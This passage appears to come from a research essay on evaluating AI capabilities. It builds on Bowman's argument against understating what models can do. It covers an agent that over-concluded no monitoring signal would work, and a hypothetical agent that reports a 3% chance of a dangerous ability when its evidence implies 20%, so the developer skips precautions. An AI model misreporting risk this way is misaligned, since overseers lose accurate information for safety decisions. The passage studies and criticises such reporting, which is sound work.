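Bowman argued against playing down a system's abilities, even to discourage companies from using it recklessly. A company that can see the system working, he said, will stop listening to researchers who say it doesn't, including when they warn about real harms. He also argued that understatement leaves people less prepared for more capable systems, which looks like a stronger argument now given how quickly language models have improved since 2021.

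Many of Bowman's examples are also overclaims in the sense used here, because the authors claimed more about a model's limits than their evidence supported. The agent that tested six signals and concluded that no signal would work made the same kind of mistake. An evaluator that looks only for exaggerated claims of success would miss such mistakes.

Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should say which kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. Reports of safety tests should probably also say how hard the researchers tried to get the model to succeed. If they gave it one attempt and no tools, its failure to complete an attack is only weak evidence that it can't.

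Understating a danger can lead directly to a bad decision. Suppose an agent's evidence implies a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that missing a real danger would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer should then take precautions whenever the probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the agent has learned from penalties for bold claims to report 3%, the developer will skip the precautions. Inflating the figure to 60% would lead to the right decision this time, but the developer might trust the agent's next warning less.
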